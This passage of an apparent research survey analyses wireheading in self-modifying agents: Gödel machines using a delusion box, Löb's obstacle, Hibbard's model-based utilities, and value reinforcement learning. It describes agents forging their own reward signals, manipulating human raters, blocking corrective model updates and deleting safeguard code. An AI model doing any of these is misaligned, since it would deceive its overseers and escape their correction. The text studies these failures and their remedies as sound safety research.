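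Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes this test globally optimal. The value of carrying on includes the gains from every later rewrite the searcher would find, so the machine can't just take the first small gain. Suppose rewrite A would raise the machine's expected total reward from 100 to 110 but erase the proof searcher. If the searcher kept running, it would find rewrite B tomorrow and raise the total to 150. Carrying on is then worth about 150, so the target theorem for A is false. A version of A that kept the searcher might pass, because the machine could then collect both gains.

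"Globally optimal" means only that making a rewrite is better than waiting for the current searcher to find another one. The rewrite need not be the best of all possible programs, and the machine does not make improvements it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. A mistaken axiom about the environment could lead to a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is useful.

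### A new goal has to satisfy the old one

Schmidhuber argues that the machine will not swap its utility function for a bogus one that promises enormous rewards. His reason is that the present function appears on both sides of the target theorem, so a new function must be better by the standard of the old one.

Suppose a chess machine's utility function counts expected wins, and the machine expects to win 60 of its remaining 100 games. It considers switching to a function that always returns the maximum. With that function it would have no reason to play well and might win no games. The machine judges the switch by its current function, so if it would win none, the target theorem would have to state that 0 is greater than 60, which can't be proved from true axioms. The machine could still replace a slow utility function with a faster one that always gives the same values.

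The protection also applies to attempts to remove it, whereas the machine could delete a built-in revulsion. A rewrite that disabled the checking routine would first have to pass the check, and the proof would have to account for all the later rewrites the change made possible. Everitt and colleagues later proved a more general theorem about agents that judge the future by their present utility function.

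### Why the machine still uses the delusion box

The proof requirement protects the formula for utility but not the rewards that go into it. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two specific bits of memory are both 1. Only outside inputs can change those bits, but the reward is the same whether the input comes from a tidy room or a forged signal. This is why Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would still use their delusion box.

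Take a room-tidying Gödel machine with 1,000 steps left to run. Honest work pays 0.6 per step, and no step can pay more than 1. The box takes 10 unpaid steps to set up and then pays 1 at every step. A program that starts on the box immediately will collect 990. If the machine keeps its current program, it will do at least one more step of honest work. Should it work honestly for d steps and then turn to the box, it will collect

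0.6d + (1,000 − d − 10) = 990 − 0.4d,

which is less than 990 for every d of 1 or more. If it never uses the box, it collects 600. Switching now therefore beats anything the current program could do later. Once the machine has established how the box works, the target theorem takes a few lines of arithmetic.

To prove that a new way of tidying is better than the old one, the machine would have to reason about furniture, dirt and the people who live in the rooms. The searcher is likely to find the short proof about the box first. If the machine's utility is the reward it receives, the proof requirement may therefore favour wireheading over better tidying.

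Schmidhuber's own examples support this conclusion. In one, the best policy is to press a lever forever, and a short proof from a very simple set of axioms shows that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. In another, reward comes from repeating an action that activates a "pleasure center", and the machine may delete most of its software to do this faster. Schmidhuber (2007) repeats that a rewrite can be globally optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher. He describes environments that reward a machine for becoming dumber as "uninteresting", but a delusion box can turn any environment into such an environment.

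The machine may not even need to rewrite itself to use the box. It requires a proof only before it changes its software, so the program that deals with the outside world could operate the box as an ordinary action, without a proof.

Schmidhuber's definition also allows utility to depend on the state of the environment. If the utility function scored the state of the rooms rather than the reward signal, the machine would gain nothing by forging rewards. The proof requirement would help it keep that goal, but its designers would still have to write the utility function.

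### Löb's theorem and the trouble with successors

Many useful rewrites leave a proof searcher in place, so the new version will also rewrite itself based on its own proofs. To approve such a successor, the machine has to prove that the successor's later decisions will be good before it can predict them. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this surprisingly hard.

Let T be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in it. People who rely on T assume that whatever it proves is true. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can also prove φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove this sentence for every φ. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, the sentence is equivalent to "T is consistent", and if T proved that, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

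The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because T can check its own proofs, and the two together give φ. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". Now assume T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together these give "if T proves L, then φ", which is L. T therefore proves L, and so by the first step it proves φ.

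Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying machines in 2013 and named the problem the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes the problem in a simplified machine that has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The machine follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. The machine is considering a successor of the same design, which will also rely on T.

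The successor will either take its default action, which the machine already considers acceptable, or take an action that T has proved to be at least as good. In the second case, the machine has to infer that the action is at least as good from the fact that T proves it is. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs to be able to make this inference for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T can justify the inference for all of them only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default. The default would then be the worst action available, which is absurd. The machine therefore can't approve a successor that an engineer would consider obviously safe.

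A Gödel machine has a further problem because, by default, it remains a Gödel machine. It cannot prove that its own system is consistent, and an inconsistent system can prove any statement. The machine therefore cannot rule out that, if left unmodified, it would find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy and carry it out. This means it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than making no change. Schmidhuber expected some of these proofs to be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time it takes to install. Fallenstein and Soares's argument casts doubt on that, since the faster searcher will also act on its proofs.

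Neither problem stops the rewrite in the delusion box example. A program that only holds the box at 1 contains no proof system, so the machine can approve it without relying on any later proofs. The limit of 990 − 0.4d holds even if the unmodified machine happens to find the best possible policy, because no policy can make up for the lost step. The obstacle could block a harmless improvement to the proof searcher without preventing the machine from wireheading.

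### Ways round the obstacle

Giving the machine an axiom that its own proofs are reliable doesn't work, because Löb's theorem implies that the axiom makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. A machine has the goal of getting a button pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it does nothing. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button.

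Another remedy is to use a series of proof systems. T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and after seven rewrites the machine uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves that the next can be trusted, so the machine never runs out of rewrites. The proofs establish this trust only for statements that a computer can check one moment at a time, such as "up to time t, the machine has not destroyed the world". This is enough for a goal of discounted total reward if the machine can compute the rewards, the discount factors and their total exactly. But Fallenstein and Soares had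 difficulty extending their techniques to the Gödel machine itself.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) changes the logic instead. It adds the notion that a statement is "assertible", with nonstandard rules that let a system verify its own soundness in a limited sense. The paper also considers a simpler solution, in which the successor may think but not act. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, which is again a form of isolation.

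The problem extends beyond mathematical proof to logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper proposes two new logics that avoid the contradiction by dropping some of the usual assumptions about knowledge and belief.

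Löb's theorem may not limit machines that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents which maximise expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents choose the action or policy they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. One proof assumes fairness, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Another also assumes that the agent's separate decisions don't work against each other. Demski and his coauthors are unhappy with the second assumption because it comes close to assuming the trust they want to explain.

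The fairness assumption is also a weak point when it comes to wireheading. If a machine can edit the part of its memory that holds its reward, it can raise its utility without changing its outward behaviour. Fallenstein and Soares report a different fault in an earlier probabilistic system, which was designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle but fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

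### No certifier catches every improvement

Even a machine that trusted its own proofs would miss some improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic certifier can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

A certifier V receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and accepts or rejects q. Suppose p scores 0. A hostile designer can write q so that it runs V on the pair (p, q) and then makes V's verdict wrong. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and scores 0, so V has accepted a program no better than p. If V rejects q, q outputs 1 and scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way.

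The result depends on several assumptions:

- The certifier is a computer program that always gives an answer.
- Proposed programs can run for any length of time and can contain a copy of the certifier.
- The score depends only on what a program computes, and some achievable score is higher than another.
- The certifier must be right about every possible pair of programs.

The paper includes a computer-checked version of its main theorems. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for certifiers is close to Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. But they extend it to a seemingly easier task, in which the machine only has to find one improvement in a stream of proposals. Random choices don't help the certifier if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair. Secrecy makes the hostile program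 harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a certifier that consults a person.

The theorem does not rule out narrower certifiers. One that accepts only rewrites with a valid proof, as the Gödel machine does, never approves a bad rewrite as long as its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. For wireheading, missing an improvement is less worrying than approving a bad rewrite, because the machine just keeps its current program.

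A certifier can also avoid both errors if it considers only what programs do within a fixed time limit. It runs each program up to the limit and compares the scores. The hostile program no longer causes an error, because it cannot finish running the certifier in time.

But a time limit can hide a gradual decline. A program might solve ten tasks correctly but take too long on all of them, so its measured score is 0. Each update then makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its measured score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks, even with unlimited time. The certifier was right about the measured score every time. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

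Better certification would not solve the delusion box problem. If the score is the reward received, even a perfect certifier would approve the switch to the box, because the switch would raise the score.

### Why nobody has built one

No full Gödel machine exists, partly because its axioms are hard to write. Designers could probably write a complete set for a chess program on reliable hardware, but doing so for a robot that tidies people's homes would be much harder. Schmidhuber argues that any assumption scientists can state precisely can become an axiom, and that the axioms can allow for ignorance by listing many possible environments. That is true, but the less the axioms rule out, the less the machine can prove. Real hardware also makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should treat its theorems as probably true rather than certain.

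The proof search is also slow to start. Schmidhuber guarantees that it will take at most a constant factor longer than the best proof technique, but that factor is one divided by the technique's initial probability. If the technique is 50 instructions long and the language has 16 equally likely instructions, the factor is 16^50, or about 10^60. Designers can reduce it by giving promising techniques a higher initial probability or by adding useful theorems as axioms. Schmidhuber doesn't specify which theorems to add.

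*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raises the broader objection that AI's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. Engineers usually find out whether a change to a neural network helps by testing it rather than proving it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does the same with changes to its own code. Testing made self-rewriting practical, but a good test result doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is useful.

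## Goals about the world instead of the observations: Dewey and Hibbard

A Gödel machine whose goal was tidy rooms instead of reward would gain nothing from the delusion box. But any machine has only a record of its own actions and observations to go on, so its utility function has to infer the state of the rooms from that record. Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard proposed two ways to do this.

### Scoring the whole history

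In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) gives the agent its own utility function, which scores the whole history of actions and observations instead of only the rewards. Researchers call this an observation-utility agent. If a cleaning robot considers taping a photograph of a tidy room over its camera, the function can give the predicted history a low score because it includes the taping. The robot calculates this score while planning, so it has no reason to tape up the photograph. Dewey also lets the agent be unsure which utility function is right and learn about it, an idea that value reinforcement learning takes further.

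A gridworld from 2021 shows how much this approach can do in principle. The agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting a particular tile. A reward maximiser fills all four visible tiles with fakes and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a fixed rule of action reliably does the task, some history-based reward function avoids this problem. The history records exactly what the agent did, so the function can reward following that rule and nothing else. Here it would reward an agent that steps up once, pushes the diamond to the right and then stops.

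Designers who knew those steps could simply program them, as Everitt and colleagues admit. Designers need a function that recognises a finished task in histories they never thought of, including histories with unfamiliar kinds of tampering. The function must also score histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) face this difficulty in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies.

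### Inferring the world first

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* puts a model of the world between the history and the score. It defines utility in two steps:

1. The agent infers a model. It looks for the program q that best explains its history h, which means the one with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|). Here |q| is the program's length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer has to make the history twice as probable to win.
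2. The agent scores the state of the model. The program has internal variables that stand for things in the world, and z is one possible history of their values. The utility is the average over all these possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the room is tidy, and a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, the expected utility is 0.9. Putting a photograph of a tidy room over the camera doesn't raise this number, because the model includes the photograph, so the image is no longer evidence about the room.

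Hibbard drew the idea from his own motives. For example, when his dogs are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the real world.

The agent has to learn its model, so the designers can't know in advance what the model's variables will be. Instead, they write the goal as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match to something in the model. The agent spends a training period learning about its world under a separate utility function and then switches to the real one. The description might match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this, but he accepts that the method fails in an environment nobody knows anything about.

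Some current systems have a similar structure. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), for example, extracts a structured description of the world's state, computes a reward from it, and uses the reward to rank the actions a language-model agent is considering. It is meant to improve planning, not to protect against tampering.

### An environment in which the box does not pay

One of Hibbard's two example environments contains a hidden bit, s. The environment sets s at random every fourth step and leaves it unchanged in between. At each step the agent predicts the value s will have at the next step, and it receives a utility of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. The agent normally observes s directly, but it can also switch on a delusion box, which replaces the observation with any bit the agent chooses.

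With the box off, the agent is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

With the box permanently on, the model-based agent can't see s and has to guess every time, so its average falls to 0.5. An agent whose utility depended on matching the observation instead of s would switch on the box, make it display whatever bit the agent had just named, and score 1 at every step. The box raises this agent's average by 0.125 and lowers the model-based agent's by 0.375.

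The result depends on the agent learning that s and the observation are different. It can learn this during training by switching the box on for a step or two and then off again. The observation then returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value.

The box lowers the agent's utility only by depriving it of information. An agent that has learned the timing needs to look only once every four steps, immediately after the random draw. It could leave the box on for the other three steps without losing utility. So Hibbard's design removes the gain from false observations and gives the agent a reason to keep true ones while they are useful, but it doesn't make the agent averse to the box. He notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would no longer need to observe it.

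In his other, noisier example, the world runs through a fixed cycle but has a 1% chance of departing from it at each step. If the agent doesn't look for 69 steps, the chance that nothing has disturbed the cycle is 0.99^69, or about one half. Most real environments are at least this unpredictable, so a real agent would usually have a reason to keep watching. However, both examples are small, and Hibbard does not offer a proof for any broad class of agents.

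### Mistakes in the model

The design needs an accurate model of the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives himself as an example: if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

That answer is reasonable for gross errors, but it overlooks subtle ones. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted score, which favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose a robot's model has wrongly learned that switching off the light removes stains from a carpet, because the stains vanish from the camera image. The robot will then switch off the light to clean the carpet. It is falsifying its own input, and a utility function calculated from the model can't detect this because the mistake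 is in the model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model with such errors exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. For a weaker form of exploitation, it derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan without running into the problem. So although Hibbard's design removes the incentive for deliberate self-deception, a capable planner may still deceive itself by accident.

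### Would the machine swap its goal for an easier one?

Hibbard uses a formal model to find out whether an agent would give up such a utility function. At each step, a policy chooses an action and the policy that will run next. The value of a policy is the current utility plus γ times the value of what follows. The optimal policy, π*, always chooses the pair with the highest value.

Proposition 4 states that π* always chooses itself as the next policy. It assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor change the program for π*, and that π* switches only for a strict improvement.

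The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a different policy, π′, had a strictly higher value than π*. This value is an average over the possible next observations, so π′ must have a higher value than π* after at least one of them. That would require π′ to choose a better action and successor there. But π* already chooses the best available pair, so no such π′ exists.

Hibbard illustrates the argument with a personal example in his 2013 note. He doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now.

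In 2016 Everitt and colleagues pointed out that the proposition establishes only that some optimal policy never rewrites itself, so other optimal policies might. Hibbard's agent keeps its program when keeping it and rewriting it appear equally valuable, but without this tie rule it could do either. The proposition also covers agents that are indifferent to rewrites because they overlook the effect on their later behaviour, and only the tie rule prevents these agents from rewriting themselves. Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger theorem that does not need the rule.

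Hibbard notes that the proposition applies to any utility function, so a reward maximiser would also keep its program and go on using the delusion box. The proposition also assumes that the environment can't change the program, which excludes the case Ring and Orseau studied, where the world can rewrite the agent. A machine whose code is stored on an ordinary disk would often violate that assumption.

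### The easy problem and the hard problem

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem arises when an agent predicts what its reward system will output and plans to raise that output, because it can then succeed by changing the system. The solution is to score plans with the agent's current utility function, as Dewey's and Hibbard's agents both do.

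The hard case is a goal that depends on people's feedback. If the utility function measures how much a user likes a plan, the agent can raise its utility by manipulating the user, without changing the function. Scoring plans with the present function doesn't prevent this, because a manipulated user's approval counts as success by that function.

Demski describes a system that learns to build bridges from examples people have labelled as bridge-building or not. If it learns to classify camera images, it can satisfy its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Demski's alternative, model-utility learning, is close to Hibbard's design. The system learns a model of the world only to predict well, and separately learns a classifier that takes the model's state as input instead of the images. The system should then reject even new tricks, because none of them involves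 building a bridge.

But the examples also fit an unwanted goal, which is to bring about whatever situations people labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system. It fits the labels at least as well as the intended goal, and better wherever a labeller made a mistake. More examples of cheating can't rule it out, because it agrees with every label by definition. An agent that learned this goal might try to interfere with the labelling.

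Demski suggests that people could also judge the system's hypotheses, for example by classifying imaginary situations that contain bridges but no labellers. The system would then have to explain its model in terms people understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

### When the machine can rewrite its world model

Proposition 4 might seem to imply that the machine will never improve its world model either. Suppose its present model gives cleaning fluid A a 90% chance of removing a stain and fluid B a 30% chance, and a new model would make the machine use B. According to the present model, adopting the new one would cut the chance of success from 90% to 30%, so the machine would refuse, even if B works better.

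*Model-based Utility Functions* avoids this by keeping learning out of the agent's choices. The agent's model is whichever program best explains the history so far, not one it chooses by looking ahead. This works while the learning rule is fixed, but a machine that can reprogram itself can change that rule and so partly choose what it believes.

Everitt and colleagues studied the consequences of this under the name "belief-based rewards". Their agent condenses its history into a belief state, which might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The agent predicts the future from this belief state, and the reward function computes a score from the same state. A change to the model can therefore change what the score measures, even if nobody edits the reward function.

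Suppose the seventh number in the belief state is the probability that the floor is clean, and the reward function gives more reward when that number is higher. If an update to the model makes the seventh number track whether the lights are on, the same reward function then rewards having the lights on instead of having a clean floor.

How the agent responds depends on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues analyse two cases, assuming that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions:

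- An agent that foresees that its later decisions will use a changed model may have a reason to preserve the present model (Claim 12). If it can also change its reward function, it could instead adjust the function to match the new model.
- An agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions has no reason to influence future models (Claim 13).

The first claim is weaker because tracing cause and effect through a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists.

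Neither kind of agent is ideal. Suppose an engineer wants to teach a tidying machine to recognise mould, which its present model treats as harmless shadow. The first kind might block the update, because it currently believes the updated machine would waste time scrubbing shadows. The second kind would allow the update, but it would be equally indifferent to a fault that made it believe every room was tidy. It wouldn't cause the fault in order to raise its score, which is what matters most for wireheading, but it wouldn't try to prevent the fault either.

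Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. They find the second kind of agent somewhat reassuring, because it leaves its model alone and so keeps the meaning of its beliefs stable. But further training can also change that meaning. The agent's observations must also reveal its progress at least sometimes. They do in the gridworld with fake diamonds, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later.

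A self-modifying machine might also lose touch with the evidence gradually. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that pursuing utility can push such a machine towards a closed model, which treats anything that contradicts its predictions as noise. The machine could still behave well on familiar tests, and the fault would appear only when it failed to change its beliefs in response to new evidence.

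One safeguard is to check every new world model against the agent's recorded experience. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own world model, which consists of a rulebook and a program, while the underlying language model stays fixed. The revised model must reproduce every recorded step when the system replays it. This resembles Hibbard's rule of judging a model by the history, and a false model that overstates how well things are going would be hard to adopt. A machine that could edit the record or the replay test could evade this check.

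### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

Even an improvement to the model can leave the goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it can no longer compute its utility. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

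He proposes that the agent translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. To find a good translation, he looks for a pair of maps between the models, one in each direction. The agent tests a pair by translating a state of either model into the other, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the result back. The best pair brings these predictions closest to the ones made without translation.

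He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that the corridor has five. A computer search matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It matched the new second and fourth places to the old second and third, and split the new middle place almost evenly between those two. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as common sense suggests.

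The answer is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place, the same translation would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. It is hard to say whether 0.5 is the right value for the middle place.

The criterion compares the structure of the two models without regard to the goal, so the machine has little room for a self-serving translation. But de Blanc's search produced several different answers, and he kept the best of ten runs. A machine doing its own translation might choose whichever answer made its goal easiest. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too demanding for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change.

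An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its observations, as AIXI's does, because those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the reward signal, which is the problem that goals about the world were supposed to solve. Demski's classifier can also avoid the crisis, since the system can relearn it from the original examples whenever the model changes, but this brings back the difficulty with the labels.

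### The self-modelling agent

The agents so far judge a rewrite by simulating its consequences. A machine with limited computing power can't do this for a more powerful version of itself, since it would have to carry out the more powerful version's calculations. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes that it learn from experience instead:

1. For each past step, the agent calculates a value from the utilities that actually followed.
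2. It adds these values to its history as if they were observations.
3. It learns a single model that explains both the observations and the values.
4. It uses this model to predict the value of each possible next action and takes the best one.

The agent looks ahead only to its next action, so it needs no assumption about what it will later become. If upgrades have raised its values in the past, its model learns to predict that upgrades will raise them again. In Hibbard's example, people can forecast how well an improved chess program will play before anyone builds it, because they know how a program's search depth relates to its rating.

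Self-AIXI, a later related agent, is also uncertain about its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as replacing planning entirely with a model of itself that interacts with a model of the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a similar agent, reflective AIXI. Because reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

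Hibbard wants his agent to serve human values, so its utility function simulates people to estimate how they would rate a history. He then faces a dilemma over which date's values to use. If the agent uses people's values as they evolve, it can raise its score by making people easier to please. If it applies the values of one recent date to all its past actions, it can't learn that changing people raises its score. But then its program has to keep moving that date forward, while its goal is always to satisfy the values from the date currently in use. The agent might therefore delete the part of its program that moves the date.

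Hibbard chooses the evolving values and adds a penalty. For each past action, the agent compares how people rated the resulting events before the action with how they rate the same events afterwards. If the later ratings are higher, the action gets a value of 0. He offers three versions of the test. The strictest allows no rise at any later time, another allows no rise on average, and the third gives more weight to later changes. If the ratings first fall by 1 and then rise to 1 above where they started, the action passes only the test based on the average.

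The penalty applies even to harmless changes in what people value. A machine that taught someone to play the piano would get 0 if the pupil came to value music more. The comparison also can't distinguish a change that the machine caused from one that would have happened anyway.

A more serious weakness is that the zeros apply only to past actions. They deter a new way of manipulating people only if the learned model generalises well enough, and Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will do so reliably. He suggests estimating the probability instead, since practical AI systems will probably rely on statistical learning. An estimate might be adequate for mistakes the machine can learn from, but it is much less reassuring for a rewrite that removes the penalty, because the machine would no longer have the rule that marks the rewrite as a mistake.

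## Treating reward as evidence about the goal: value reinforcement learning

Hibbard's agents need someone to describe their goal in advance, which is the hard part. Value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, spares designers most of this work. People give reward in the usual way, but the agent treats it as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward. If a chess agent receives a reward of 1 after checkmate, it learns that checkmate is probably the goal. The difficulty is making sure the agent has no reason to tamper with the reward it uses as evidence.

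### Two ways to predict the same reward

Everitt and Hutter analyse a single action followed by a single reward. Their model has five parts:

- the state s, which covers everything in the world after the action, including the agent's own sensors
- the true utility function u*, which scores states as the person or program giving the reward would score them
- the inner reward, u*(s), which that person or program sends
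- the delusion function d, which describes what the sensors do to the inner reward on its way to the agent
- the received reward r, which is d applied to the inner reward

The delusion function plays the part of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and changes nothing while the sensors work. The agent sees only r.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, which Everitt and Hutter call physics and ethics in their slides. The physics, B, predicts which state an action will lead to and which reward the sensors will then report. The ethics, C, gives each candidate utility function a probability, so it predicts what the reward ought to be in a given state. When the agent receives reward r in state s, it discards every candidate that doesn't assign r to s and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

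### Why the simple version still wireheads

The simplest agent of this kind takes the action with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s),

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and candidate functions. This looks like a plan to maximise true utility. But once the agent has received r, the only surviving candidates are those that give the state a utility of exactly r. The expected utility is therefore r, and V(a) is just the expected received reward. The agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser.

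In one of the paper's examples, a chess agent considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to a neutral position. The first, which is the true one and has a probability of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss. The second, which has a probability of 1/3, assigns 1 to a loss, as if the aim were to lose. The agent can play honestly and reach a neutral position, or it can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1.

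The agent values honest play at 0. If it cheats, it will be in a lost position with a reward of 1. Only the second function fits this, so the agent will then be certain that losing was the goal, and it therefore values cheating at 1. It prefers to cheat because cheating produces evidence for the less likely goal, which is easier to satisfy. The same problem affects agents that learn goals by watching people or asking their advice, because they too can falsify what they see or hear.

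### The constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if its physics and its ethics predict the same rewards. For every state s that the action might lead to, and every reward r, it must be true that

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

In the chess example, B predicts a reward of 1 with certainty after the agent cheats, while C gives that reward a probability of 1/3. The constraint therefore rules out cheating. It allows honest play, since both predict a reward of 0. It also allows the agent to lose honestly, but losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent plays for the neutral position.

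The constraint removes the incentive because it stops the agent from planning to change its own mind in a chosen direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate u after reward r is C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). To find the average of this over the rewards the agent expects, one multiplies by B(r | s) and adds up the results. When B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel and the average is C(u), the probability the agent started with. The value of an action then becomes

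V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The received reward has dropped out, so the agent ranks the permitted actions only by their effects on the world.

The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering with the reward is like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while opening the door.

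The agent only has to compare two probabilities, so designers don't have to list the forbidden actions or find out from the agent's internal representation whether its sensors are intact. However, the constraint does not guarantee good behaviour. Everitt and Hutter say the agent might drug people to keep them happy, depending on whether it is already fairly certain that such states have high utility.

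### What the theorem assumes

The formula without the received reward follows from the constraint alone if the agent has at least one permitted action. The theorem covers a single step, with bounded rewards and countable sets of states and utility functions. Two more assumptions make it useful in practice. First, B and C agree whenever the sensors work; otherwise the constraint would forbid honest actions. Second, the sensors go wrong only if the agent deliberately tampers with them.

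To meet the first assumption, designers could run the agent in a few situations where they know the sensors work, and calculate C from what B predicts there. In a small experiment with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen situations were enough. The agent could pick any of five world states and any of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward maximiser always fixed its sensor at the maximum reward, 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the value reinforcement learning agent to states with working sensors. According to the slides, this agent usually learned the true utility function in repeated runs. However, agents of this type sometimes stop exploring too soon.

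An example from the slides shows why the second assumption matters. An agent thinks it equally likely that people want cake or death. Whatever they want earns a reward of 1, and the alternative earns 0. Suppose the agent's sensor swaps 0 and 1. B and C still both assign each reward a probability of 1/2, so the constraint allows the swap, and the agent has no reason either to make it or to avoid it. If the agent then bakes a cake and people send a reward of 1, it receives 0 and concludes that people want death.

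Unequal probabilities usually rule out a swap, as they did in the experiment. The paper lists the swap as permitted in its chess example too, but its own definition permits it only in the neutral position. After a loss, the swap would change the probability of a reward of 1 from 1/3 to 2/3.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) deals with this weakness in general. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the conclusion it expects to reach, which is roughly what the constraint achieves. The process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can only reveal facts about the goal, not affect what the goal turns out to be. An agent can sometimes manipulate a process that is only unriggable, for example by inverting it completely. Uninfluenceable learning is safer, but designers have to settle much more in advance. To have the agent learn by asking a parent, for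 instance, they must define both "asking" and "parent".

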